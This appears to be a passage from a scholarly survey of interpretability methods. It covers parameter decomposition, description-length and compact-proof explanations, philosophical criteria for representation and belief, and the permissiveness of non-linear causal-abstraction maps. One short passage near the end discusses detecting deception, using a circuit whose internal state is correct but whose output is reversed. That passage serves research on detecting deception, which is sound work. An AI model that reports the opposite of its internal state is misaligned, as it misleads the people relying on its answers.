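A network's weights determine how it computes its activations, so a short description of the weights might capture the mechanism more closely. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced this approach, mainly on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

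VPD starts by writing each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ_c *U*_c *V*_cᵀ.

Each piece reads the hidden state along one direction, *V*_c, and writes the result along another, *U*_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The training imposes four requirements.

The pieces must add up to the original weights, and training pushes any remainder towards zero. The pieces must also be minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. A second network estimates the causal importance *g* of each piece at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The loss includes the sum of *g*ᵖ over all pieces and tokens, for some positive power *p*.

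The third and strictest demand, mechanistic faithfulness, is that removing the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, should not change the output. Training multiplies each piece by a number between *g* and 1 and penalises any difference from the original output. Nobody can check every combination, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

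The hand-built equality network shows why combinations matter. Its first layer splits into two pieces, one that compares A1 with A2 and one that compares A3 with A4. When both pairs differ, the answer is yes. Removing both pieces makes both pairs look matched, so the answer is still yes, but removing only one changes it to no. A test that removed everything at once would therefore count both comparisons as unnecessary on this input, while the stricter test correctly counts them as needed.

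The same demand, that the method tolerate unneeded pieces being left on, rules out a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a false decomposition with a custom-made piece for every training example. Each piece reproduces the network's output on its own example and counts as unneeded on all the others. This decomposition would be perfectly minimal but would reveal nothing about the network. It fails the demand because thousands of these pieces, if left on, would interfere with one another.

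The fourth demand is that each piece be simple. Each piece is already simple in one sense, because it reads one direction and writes one direction, but it can still combine two unrelated jobs. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is needed. If every *g* is 0 or 1, a piece needed on *n* tokens adds *n* log₂(1 + *n*) to the penalty, up to a constant factor.

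In the equality network, this penalty would split up the variable of interest. The piece that compares A1 with A2 is needed on 8 of the 16 inputs, which gives a penalty of 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Dividing it into one piece for "A1 is larger" and another for "A2 is larger", each needed on 4 inputs, lowers the total to 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6. Both versions satisfy the other demands equally well, so the divided one would score better under VPD. In that version no single piece corresponds to "first pair same", although the later layers use only the sum of the two neurons these pieces write to.

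### The pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 pieces in use from 24 weight matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many had recognisable roles. One responded to forms of "to be" and related verbs, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

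Some pieces also passed a causal test. Language models often have an attention head that attends mainly to the previous token. Here, a pair of pieces seemed to produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces from the same matrix had little effect. Anyone who treated heads as the natural units would have missed this shared mechanism.

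VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main run, and the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with sparse features much like those of an SAE, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. VPD's stable count is the kind of convergence that Leask and colleagues failed to find in SAEs, and it is the best evidence so far that a search for short descriptions can settle on a definite set of parts.

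The decomposition works less well as a replacement for the model. The original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.71. With all the pieces on and only the remainder missing, the loss was 2.72. With only the needed pieces on, it rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Most of what the model learned after that point therefore depends on pieces that the short description leaves out.

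Mechanistic faithfulness was also incomplete. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not total robustness, because an extensive search can exploit faint noise from parts of the network that are practically idle. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

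Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including what happens when pieces interact at nonlinear steps. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights is "merely a proxy measure" for this. A few simple pieces could interact in complicated ways, and two pieces can jointly carry one simple variable, as the equality network shows. They say that finding a general measure of a piece's computational simplicity is still an open problem.

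### The length of a whole explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the length of an entire explanation. It treats the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model, so L(model) measures the explanation's complexity and L(data given model) measures its unfaithfulness. Because researchers have complete access to the network, they can set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, instead of minimising the sum of the two terms.

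They further divide the explanation's length into a representation cost and an interpretation cost. The representation cost covers the parts and the wiring between them. For the equality task with ten item values, the table is a single part of 10,000 bits with no wiring, while the circuit has 204 bits of parts and 10 bits of wiring. Breaking a system into smaller parts lowers the representation cost only while the parts get simpler faster than the wiring grows.

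The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to explain the parts to a particular person. A rewriting might shorten the diagram by using unfamiliar nonlinear parts that take longer to explain. Gauderis and colleagues derive a "parsimony criterion", under which a rewriting improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. They also prove that compression always meets this criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to things that are easier to interpret. But the result applies only if researchers can find such a code, and to choose one they would already need to know a good deal about what people find easy to interpret.

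In the exact version of the framework, each original part must correspond to some portion of the rewritten diagram that does the same job. In the approximate version, which Gauderis and colleagues expect people to use in practice, only the overall outputs have to stay close. Under that version, the three-gate circuit would be an acceptable rewriting of the network with two separate detectors, even though that network has no single B1. Their stricter condition, that an explanation must let someone reconstruct each part it explains, helps only after someone has chosen the parts.

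Length is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The table posits no intermediate variables and the circuit posits two, so the table is simpler by the first measure however many item values there are. By the second, the circuit is simpler when there are three or more values. Supporters of short descriptions generally mean the second or third measure, because a single "entity" can be arbitrarily complicated.

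### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Compact proofs avoid some of these choices, because an explanation is judged by what it lets someone prove about the network's actual weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number can instead write a shorter proof that checks each step of the mechanism.

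The equality task with ten item values shows how a variable shortens a proof. Checking every input takes 10,000 runs. If a network computes B1 and B2 in separate places and then combines them, one can check the first comparison on 100 pairs, the second on another 100, and the last step on the four combinations of B1 and B2, which makes 204 checks in total. This proof fails for a network with a separate neuron for each input, because there is no intermediate value through which every first pair acts, so each of the 10,000 neurons needs its own check. The network with two detectors makes every comparison twice, so its proof takes about 404 checks. Proof length can therefore distinguish three networks that behave identically, including two that gave the same results under interchange interventions.

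Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds for a proof of a given length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities philosophers of science look for in an explanation, including accuracy and simplicity.

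The main obstacle is noise. The value that carries B1 is exactly 0 or 1 in the hand-built network, but in a trained network it will vary slightly with the particular items. A proof has to allow for the worst possible variation at every step. Gross and colleagues found that these small, structureless errors compound as the proof moves through the network, until a short proof guarantees very little. So a variable may describe almost everything a network does in practice without supporting a useful short proof about it.

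## Philosophical accounts that require several conditions at once

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Harding asks what would make this explanation true. BERT would need an internal state that misrepresents the word's part of speech. A probe can show that the activations carry information about part of speech, and an intervention can show that they affect the answer, but neither result by itself explains how the state could be wrong.

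Harding therefore requires a pattern of activations to meet three conditions: it must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The "pattern" is the whole set of hidden states that one layer produces across the task's inputs, because we can't interpret a single vector on its own, just as we can't interpret a single message in an unknown code. Harding takes the conditions from existing philosophical theories and sees them as building blocks for a theory of representation. In practice, she says, interpretability researchers can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

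### Turning the criteria into experiments

The information criterion is the easiest to test, because a probe that predicts the property well on held-out inputs satisfies it.

Testing use is harder, because nobody knows how the later layers extract the property. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A plausible stand-in predicts the property well and is simple, for example linear and no larger than necessary. The experimenter then changes the hidden state so that every such probe's predictions of the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network's output gets worse in a way that fits the property, the network was using the information.

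A referee gave Harding an example of why the fit matters. A model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the experimenter erases the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both should move to about 50%. If the model instead switches to "was", its score may drop just as far, but the drop is no evidence that the model was using that information.

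To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the hidden state so that the stand-in probes' outputs move towards the true value. In the example, they push the state for "waltzes" from "verb" towards "noun". If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that hidden state had misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't rise, the explanation fails for that layer, though it may still hold for another.

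No real experiment can try every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding suggests training several probes as a sample, and comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size. The evidence for a representation is then a matter of degree. She also allows that if two properties cannot be changed separately, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

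### The criteria applied to the second pair

The hand-built equality network is small enough that all three tests can be run on B2, "second pair same". A linear probe reads B2 perfectly from the sum of the third and fourth neurons, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Setting both neurons to 0.25 makes the sum 0.5, which the probe cannot classify. The network's answer then depends only on the first pair, and the number of correct answers falls from 16 to 8. B2 therefore passes the tests for information and use.

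Even here, the requirement to leave other properties unchanged has to be relaxed somewhat, because the same two neurons also show which item is larger. If the network's state establishes that A3 is larger than A4, it also establishes that they differ, so no intervention can remove the information about whether they match while preserving the information about which is larger. An experimenter has to exempt properties that are logically tied to the one being tested.

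The network never makes a mistake by itself, so an experimenter can test for misrepresentation only by forcing a mistake, as in the earlier example of the two smiling faces. Restoring the right value of B2 then corrects the answer. But an experimenter can force a wrong value on any variable that a network uses, so forced errors add little to the use criterion. The difficult cases are mistakes that a trained network makes without interference.

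### When a mistake counts as misrepresentation

Suppose the items are digits from 0 to 9, and a trained network answers correctly except when the second pair is 3 followed by 8. On those 100 of the 10,000 inputs, the activations that carry B2 take the value they normally have for a matching pair, and the network's answer is wrong. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents 3 and 8 as the same.

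Geiger, Harding and Icard explain why causal abstraction does not support this description by itself. Let B2\* mean "the items match, or they are 3 followed by 8". A circuit with B2\* in place of B2 fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that circuit, and none of its internal variables has misrepresented anything. One can redescribe any such mistake by writing it into the variable's definition.

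Calling the mistake a misrepresentation, then, requires preferring the circuit with B2 even though it is less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard tentatively offer two reasons for this preference. First, the network may belong to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, which would make the B2 circuit an ideal towards which the network moves. Second, the B2 circuit is simpler, and a general practice of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. According to many philosophical theories, a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent. If those theories are right, some preference for simpler or more ideal descriptions is part of what it means to represent something.

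The first reason is strongest while a network is still training, because each wrong answer then pushes the weights towards the rule. It is weaker once training ends and the weights stop changing. Harding notes that a training objective makes a network's task easier to specify than an animal's, but also that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives. She therefore lets the researcher stipulate the task and the property. Her test classifies 3 and 8 as a misrepresentation of sameness, because correcting the hidden state corrects all 100 answers. But B2\* also passes her tests for information and use, so the tests don't show which of the two properties the researcher should have chosen.

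The definition of information matters here too. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Under that definition, a state that carried the information "these match" could never be wrong. Mutual information, which Harding uses, is a statistical relation across many inputs, so it allows exceptions.

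### Three levels of representation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) discusses a similar problem in the brain. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an area of the brain responds in exactly the same way to real faces and to these outlets. The area might represent faces and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "faces or face-like objects". Baker and colleagues think the answer depends on which of three conceptions of representation a researcher is using.

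At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This conception doesn't allow for error, so the brain area represents the longer category. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image may reach to the wrong side of a cup, but her visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so at this level one can't attribute her mistake to misrepresentation.

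At the second level, the information must be useful for some goal or stored in a usable format, and ideally both. Information can meet one condition without the other. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but irrelevant to finding food, while the retina's signals contain an object's identity in a form that needs much more processing. A researcher can now define error in two ways. If the researcher assumes that the system's task is to recognise other people, a face response to an outlet is a mistake. If the researcher assumes that later areas can only use a linear decoder, the cases that such a decoder gets wrong are mistakes, even if a more powerful decoder could separate them.

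The third level requires that the state affect what happens later. A misrepresentation is then a state that contributed to a particular error by having an effect that would have been appropriate in other circumstances, as when a robot hand closes on empty air as though something were there. Baker and colleagues add a second possibility, misuse, in which the information is correct but the system acts on it wrongly, and suggest that the prism glasses may be an example.

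They regard the levels as suited to different research projects and don't rank them. The activations for 3 and 8 fit the third-level description well, because they make the network answer as if the pair matched. But "as if the pair matched" already describes the state in terms of B2. Someone who prefers B2\* would say the activations had their normal effect for a pair of that kind. Even after tracing the cause of a mistake, we still have to choose between the descriptions.

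### Simplicity and being hard to vary

If we use simplicity to make this choice, how we measure it matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi began with a practical version of the same problem. Two research groups had published contradictory explanations of how the same model performed the same algorithmic task, and both looked valid. In response, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Three of these virtues bear directly on B2 and B2\*.

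Parsimony, the number of entities posited, doesn't distinguish the two circuits, because each has two intermediate variables. Conciseness, the number of bits needed to state the explanation, slightly favours B2. In a language that already has a word for sameness, B2\* needs about 7 extra bits to name one pair out of 100.

The third virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ancient astronomers could rescue circular orbits from almost any observation by adding another small circle, or epicycle. A good explanation should not be open to improvement by such patches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if no small edit raises

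log(probability of the data given *E*) − complexity of *E*.

On this definition B2\* scores much better than B2. Without the exception, B2 fits the answers best if the 100 wrong ones are treated as random errors at a rate of 1%, which gives the full set of 10,000 answers a log₂ probability of about −808. Adding "except 3 followed by 8" makes the description 7 bits longer and raises the log₂ probability to 0. If the network failed on only one complete input, such as 5, 5, 3, 8, the exception would add about 13 bits to the description and raise the log₂ probability by about 15, so the scores would be nearly equal. The more systematic a mistake is, the stronger the case for writing it into the variable, which is awkward because systematic mistakes are the ones people most want to explain as misrepresentation.

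B2 does better on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation handles data that nobody had when it was proposed. Suppose researchers test the network on letters, and it again follows the rule apart from a few odd pairs. Sameness still predicts most of the answers, but the exception for 3 and 8 doesn't help predict which pairs of letters will be exceptions. This is a good reason to use B2 to predict the network's answers on untested inputs, but it doesn't show that the network's variable for digits was B2.

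A further virtue, co-explanation, measures how much more probable an explanation makes several observations together than one would expect from their separate probabilities:

log [probability of all the data given *E* / product of the probabilities of each observation given *E*].

In the earlier example of two responses to one stimulus, each trial with both responses adds log₂(0.41/0.25), or about 0.71 bits, for the shared inner state and nothing for separate routes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that current work on circuits does poorly on this virtue because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and pay little attention to how circuits share parts. A variable that helped explain several behaviours would be harder to dismiss as a convenient summary of one.

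### Representation without a condition on error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids the problem by dropping the misrepresentation criterion. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman doesn't claim that all four conditions are necessary.

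His running example is a map of Toronto. If its owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, its information about streets would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the owner does nothing that depends on that information. The last condition prevents an internal state from representing everything it happens to correlate with.

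Yetman argues that whether a state correctly represents or misrepresents something can't explain a system's success or failure without an account of how the system uses that state. For example, someone with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they always align its compass rose the wrong way round, and a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who never leaves them. Yetman concludes that the possibility of misrepresentation should not be one of the tests for whether a system has representations.

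These examples do show that accuracy and success do not always coincide. They are less effective against the idea that representations must be capable of error. The highway example works only because the rest of the map is wrong, and the map can be wrong about those streets only if it represents them. Harding's criterion also requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Knowledge gives Yetman a better reply, because he regards it as a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

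Leaving out error also leaves open exactly what the network represents. The digit network's activations carry information about B2\* as much as about sameness, and its behaviour depends on those activations fairly robustly. Yetman's conditions therefore support the claim that the network represents something close to sameness, but they don't establish whether it represents sameness or B2\*.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, and the explanation loses generality if the map counts as a representation only for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman instead ties representation to behaviour related to the feature, whatever the task. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a network represents something, though Harding's narrower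 claims are closer to what an experiment can establish. A sensible compromise is to state results for the task tested and treat the general claim as a prediction about other tasks.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, address the more specific question of when an internal state of a language model works like a belief. Such a state would mark sentences as true or false, and the model would use the mark when generating text. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

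The first condition is accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that its beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain why a model performs well. The standard resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle that an interpreter must start by assuming that a speaker is mostly right about obvious things. Accuracy alone can't identify belief, because a usable test set contains only settled claims, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. As with B2 and B2\*, several candidate variables agree on the available data.

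The second standard, coherence, requires the state to respect logic and meaning. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the negation of either as false. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Coherence is also too weak by itself, since "what most Westerners believe" might satisfy it nearly as well as truth. Earlier methods that looked for accuracy alone or coherence alone gave unreliable results on negated sentences.

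Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work in every domain, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A model that stored truth along one direction but reversed the direction for some subjects would fail this standard. The last standard, use, requires that the model tend to rely on the state when it produces text, and in a role appropriate for belief. Yetman regards the first three standards as conditions on belief, not on representation in general.

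Coherence could still help with 3 and 8, because it gives a reason to call something an error without counting bits. If the network treats 3 followed by 8 as a match but 8 followed by 3 as a mismatch, its outputs can't all be correct about sameness, since sameness doesn't depend on order. That favours calling the exception a mistake. If the network treats both orders as matches, its outputs are consistent with a slightly coarser category that groups 3 and 8 together, as someone might group two shades of blue. In that case "same category" is a perfectly good variable, and the claim that the network misrepresents sameness needs other support.

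### A circuit that gets everything wrong

The accounts disagree more openly about the three-gate circuit for binary items when its last gate is reversed, so that it answers no whenever B1 and B2 agree. This circuit gets all 16 answers wrong, although both intermediate variables are always correct.

Harding's test, taken literally, implies that the circuit doesn't use B2 to perform the equality task. The test requires performance to get worse, but replacing B2 with a coin flip would raise the expected number of correct answers from 0 to 8. B2 doesn't misrepresent the second pair either, since it already has the correct value. For Yetman, B2 represents sameness as well as it did before, because the circuit's behaviour still depends on it reliably. The case is just like that of the traveller who holds the compass rose the wrong way round. B2 also counts as a representation under Baker and colleagues'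 third level, where the failure is a case of misuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues apply whether or not the system succeeds, so an explanation that mentions B2 and the reversed gate scores as well as the original explanation did for the working circuit.

Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief partly to detect deception, and this circuit is about the simplest model of a system whose internal state is right but whose output is the opposite. Saying that B2 still represents sameness is more useful for detecting deception and for repairing the circuit, because the repair is to change the last gate and leave B2 alone. Harding could reach the same verdict by restating the task as "answer yes if the two relations differ", which the circuit does perfectly. But if researchers may always restate the task to fit the outputs, no network ever makes a mistake, and there are no errors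 for misrepresentation to explain.

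## How flexible the map from activations to variables may be

A researcher who may choose any map from activations to variables will always find the variable they are looking for, just as one who may restate the task whenever a network fails will never find a mistake. Philosophers ran into this problem decades ago, when they asked why we shouldn't say that a stone computes.

### Why a stone seems to compute

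Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against the idea that a physical system performs a computation whenever some map takes its successive states to those of a computational model. Geiger, Harding and Icard call these "triviality" arguments and trace an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss.

Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 20 to 22 degrees. Let 20 degrees stand for "the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1", 21 degrees for "B1 and B2 are both 1", and 22 degrees for "the answer is yes". Under this map, the stone goes through the states of the three-gate circuit in the right order. The map only requires the stone to be in three different states at three different times, so the same method works for any program and any object that changes.

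David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the map must also respect causal structure. He described computations as automata whose states are vectors with several components. A system implements such an automaton only if it divides into parts that match the components and affect one another as the components do. The stone fails this test because its single temperature doesn't divide into separate parts for B1 and B2. The map also doesn't specify what the stone would have done if the second pair had differed.

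Causal abstraction makes this demand precise. Its definition requires only that the alignment map be invertible, so that researchers can translate an altered state back into activations. The map doesn't have to be a rotation, as it is in distributed alignment search (DAS), or even be simple.

### A circuit translated into another

Geiger, Harding and Icard show what a more permissive map can do with the circuit that contains an idle unit. Let D1 be the idle unit for "first pair same" and D2 the unit that computes the whole answer. Now describe the circuit with new coordinates:

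(*d*₁, *d*₂) → (*d*₁, *d*₁ XNOR *d*₂).

The map is invertible because applying it twice restores the original values. D2 is 1 exactly when the two pairs have the same relation, so the second new coordinate always equals B2, "second pair same". In these coordinates the output is B1 XNOR B2, and the circuit becomes the three-gate circuit.

Interventions match as well. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both units are 1, and so are B1 and B2. To change B1 to 0 without changing B2, we translate the pair (0, 1) back into D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The answer switches to no, as it does in the three-gate circuit. But D1 still has no effect on the answer, which switched only because the map also changed D2. The map uses its own XNOR to compute the new value of D2, so it contains the last gate of the three-gate circuit.

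The experiment that first showed the unit was idle can't rule out this description. Overwriting D1 alone leaves the answer unchanged. In the new coordinates, this intervention flips both B1 and B2, and the three-gate circuit also predicts no change when both flip.

Restricting the map to linear functions does rule it out. A linear swap shifts D2 by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source and the base. In one case, the base has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, and the source has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. In another, the base has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, and the source has D1 = 1 and D2 = 1. The source differs from the base in the same way in both cases, with D1 higher by 1 and D2 unchanged, so a linear swap must shift D2 by the same amount in both. But changing B1 should raise D2 in the first case and lower it in the second, so no linear map can produce both changes.

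Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people would say someone who used this circuit had not found the three-gate solution. But they point out that the map gives perfect control in principle. Every intervention on the three-gate circuit has a counterpart in this one with the predicted effect, and one can change either variable without affecting the other.

### The theorem and its assumptions

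In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues extend this result far beyond one circuit. They prove that if a network solves a task, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for that task is a causal abstraction of the network, provided that the alignment map can be any invertible function. The result covers interchange interventions, including those whose source run already contains an intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

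- The possible inputs are countable. This is true of text and digital images, but not of vectors of exact real numbers.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would make the network strictly prefer it. Language models with large vocabularies could violate this in theory, though it seems to be rare in practice.
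- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

The binary equality task illustrates the proof. We number the 16 inputs and give the hidden state for input *k* the new coordinates (*k*, *k*). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can work out B1 from the first and everything else from the second. If we swap the first coordinate of a source *j* into a base *k*, we get (*j*, *k*). When *j* and *k* differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it maps back to. We choose an unused one that makes the network give the same output as the three-gate circuit would with B1 from input *j* and B2 from input *k*. Once we have done this for all 240 mixed pairs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

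The general proof does the same thing one layer at a time. Because the network is continuous, any hidden state that clearly produces a given answer has uncountably many neighbours that produce it too. Only countably many mixed states have to be matched to these neighbours, so there are always enough. The last step extends the map to all other hidden states while keeping it invertible.

This construction does not depend on how the network computes its answers. The 240 answers come from the circuit, so the map must contain either a table of them or the circuit itself.

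### What follows from it

The theorem covers only algorithms that agree with the network on every ordinary input, so it doesn't show that any algorithm aligns with any network. For a network that solves the equality task, the three-gate circuit, the circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and the procedure that counts 1s would all be perfect abstractions. Behaviour can't distinguish between these algorithms. Interventions were supposed to, but they can't either when the maps are unrestricted.

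The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists. It may be impossible to learn that map from a limited number of examples, and a learned map may fail on new inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to maps restricted to rotations. For example, the network with one neuron per row has no linear subspace that matches the circuit on every swap.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to older results showing that successful behaviour guarantees some corresponding structure inside an agent, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm. The proof does provide such control, but it is of little use, because building the map requires knowing the desired answer for every mixed state, and someone who knows that could just overwrite the output.

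### Maps learned from data

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They reused the training procedure of DAS with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best groups of them. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits the state into halves *x*₁ and *x*₂ and computes

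*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂), *y*₂ = *x*₂ + *G*(*y*₁),

where *F* and *G* are small neural networks. However complicated *F* and *G* are, one can recover *x*₂ by subtracting *G*(*y*₁) from *y*₂, and then *x*₁ by subtracting *F*(*x*₂) from *y*₁. More layers or wider ones make the map more flexible.

The first experiment used a network trained on the richer, four-number version of the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality relations fell substantially by the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With RevNets, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The drop therefore depends on the kind of map, though it had looked like evidence about where the network combines the two relations.

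Distances between hidden states help explain this. Among sampled inputs that differed in at least one relation, the two closest hidden states in the third layer were about 0.015 apart. The network had therefore not erased the relations, even if it no longer used them, and a flexible enough map can recover them.

With the most flexible RevNets, IIA in the first layer was over 80% even when the equality network had random weights. An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, but the 16-input example shows how IIA can still be high. If a network got all 16 ordinary inputs wrong, the map could still give the right answer for all 240 mixed pairs. Only the 16 pairs with identical base and source would fail, for an IIA of 93.75%.

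### Language models that have learned nothing

The other main experiment used indirect object identification, in which a model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names. If the text introduces A and then B, the answer is B when A gives something and A when B does.

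Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet with random weights, models of every size reached 100% IIA when a RevNet was used at the middle layer. The two smallest models scored somewhat lower after full training than before it. They suggest that these models' hidden states had clustered around a few directions, which would make it harder for the map to extract the information it needs.

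The results over the course of training are more informative. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA before the model learns the task | IIA at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near perfect, even with random weights | Near perfect |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 | Near perfect |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Lower | Perfect |
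| Linear | Lower, roughly following the model's own accuracy | Close to perfect |

Training therefore has a real effect on the network, since it makes simpler maps sufficient, as it also did for the equality network. But anyone who used only the eight-layer RevNet would have found the variable at every stage, including when the weights were random.

### An algorithm the maps could not fit

One algorithm for the equality task copies the first item into an internal variable and then computes the answer in one step. By the reasoning behind the theorem, some map should align this algorithm with the trained network. But in the experiments, IIA stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, with the identity map, linear maps and RevNets.

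Looking for the reason, Sutter and colleagues found that with the usual 1.28 million training examples, IIA for this algorithm never passed 55%, even on the training examples. With only 1,000 examples, it passed 99%. The RevNet apparently had the capacity to memorise a thousand swaps but not a million. Hidden states for different items also lay very close together when both equality relations were the same. In the third layer, the closest of these were about 0.0003 apart, roughly a 45th of the distance between states that differed in a relation.

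Geiger, Harding and Icard say that these experiments found the required maps strikingly difficult to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. That fits the first-item algorithm but not the others, for which RevNets often came close to 100%. So in practice a flexible map makes the test much weaker but doesn't make it trivial. A network computing equality has little need to keep the variable that the test failed to find in an accessible form.

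### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. It excludes the translated circuit and the lookup tables in the proof, and it fits the idea that a later layer can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when we have reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly.

Some networks don't store each variable in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and some used "onion" representations. In these, each symbol has its own direction, and only the size of the vector gives the symbol's position, so the positions form concentric shells. Suppose the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then has the hidden state 1.01*a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the directions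 for the two symbols. The first and third symbols share the direction *a*, so no subspace holds the third symbol alone, although a non-linear map could separate the two by size.

The evidence from large language models is less clear. The circle for days of the week and the helix for numbers both count as linear if a variable may occupy several coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model carries a causal variable in a truly non-linear form. They also mention a model trained on the game Othello, for which researchers reported a non-linear encoding of the board that others later disputed. Most of the searches they list used linear methods, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the lack of known non-linear cases.

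Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too were supplying part of the solution. Neuroscientists have the same disagreement about maps from brain activity to computational models, with some considering arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others needlessly restrictive.

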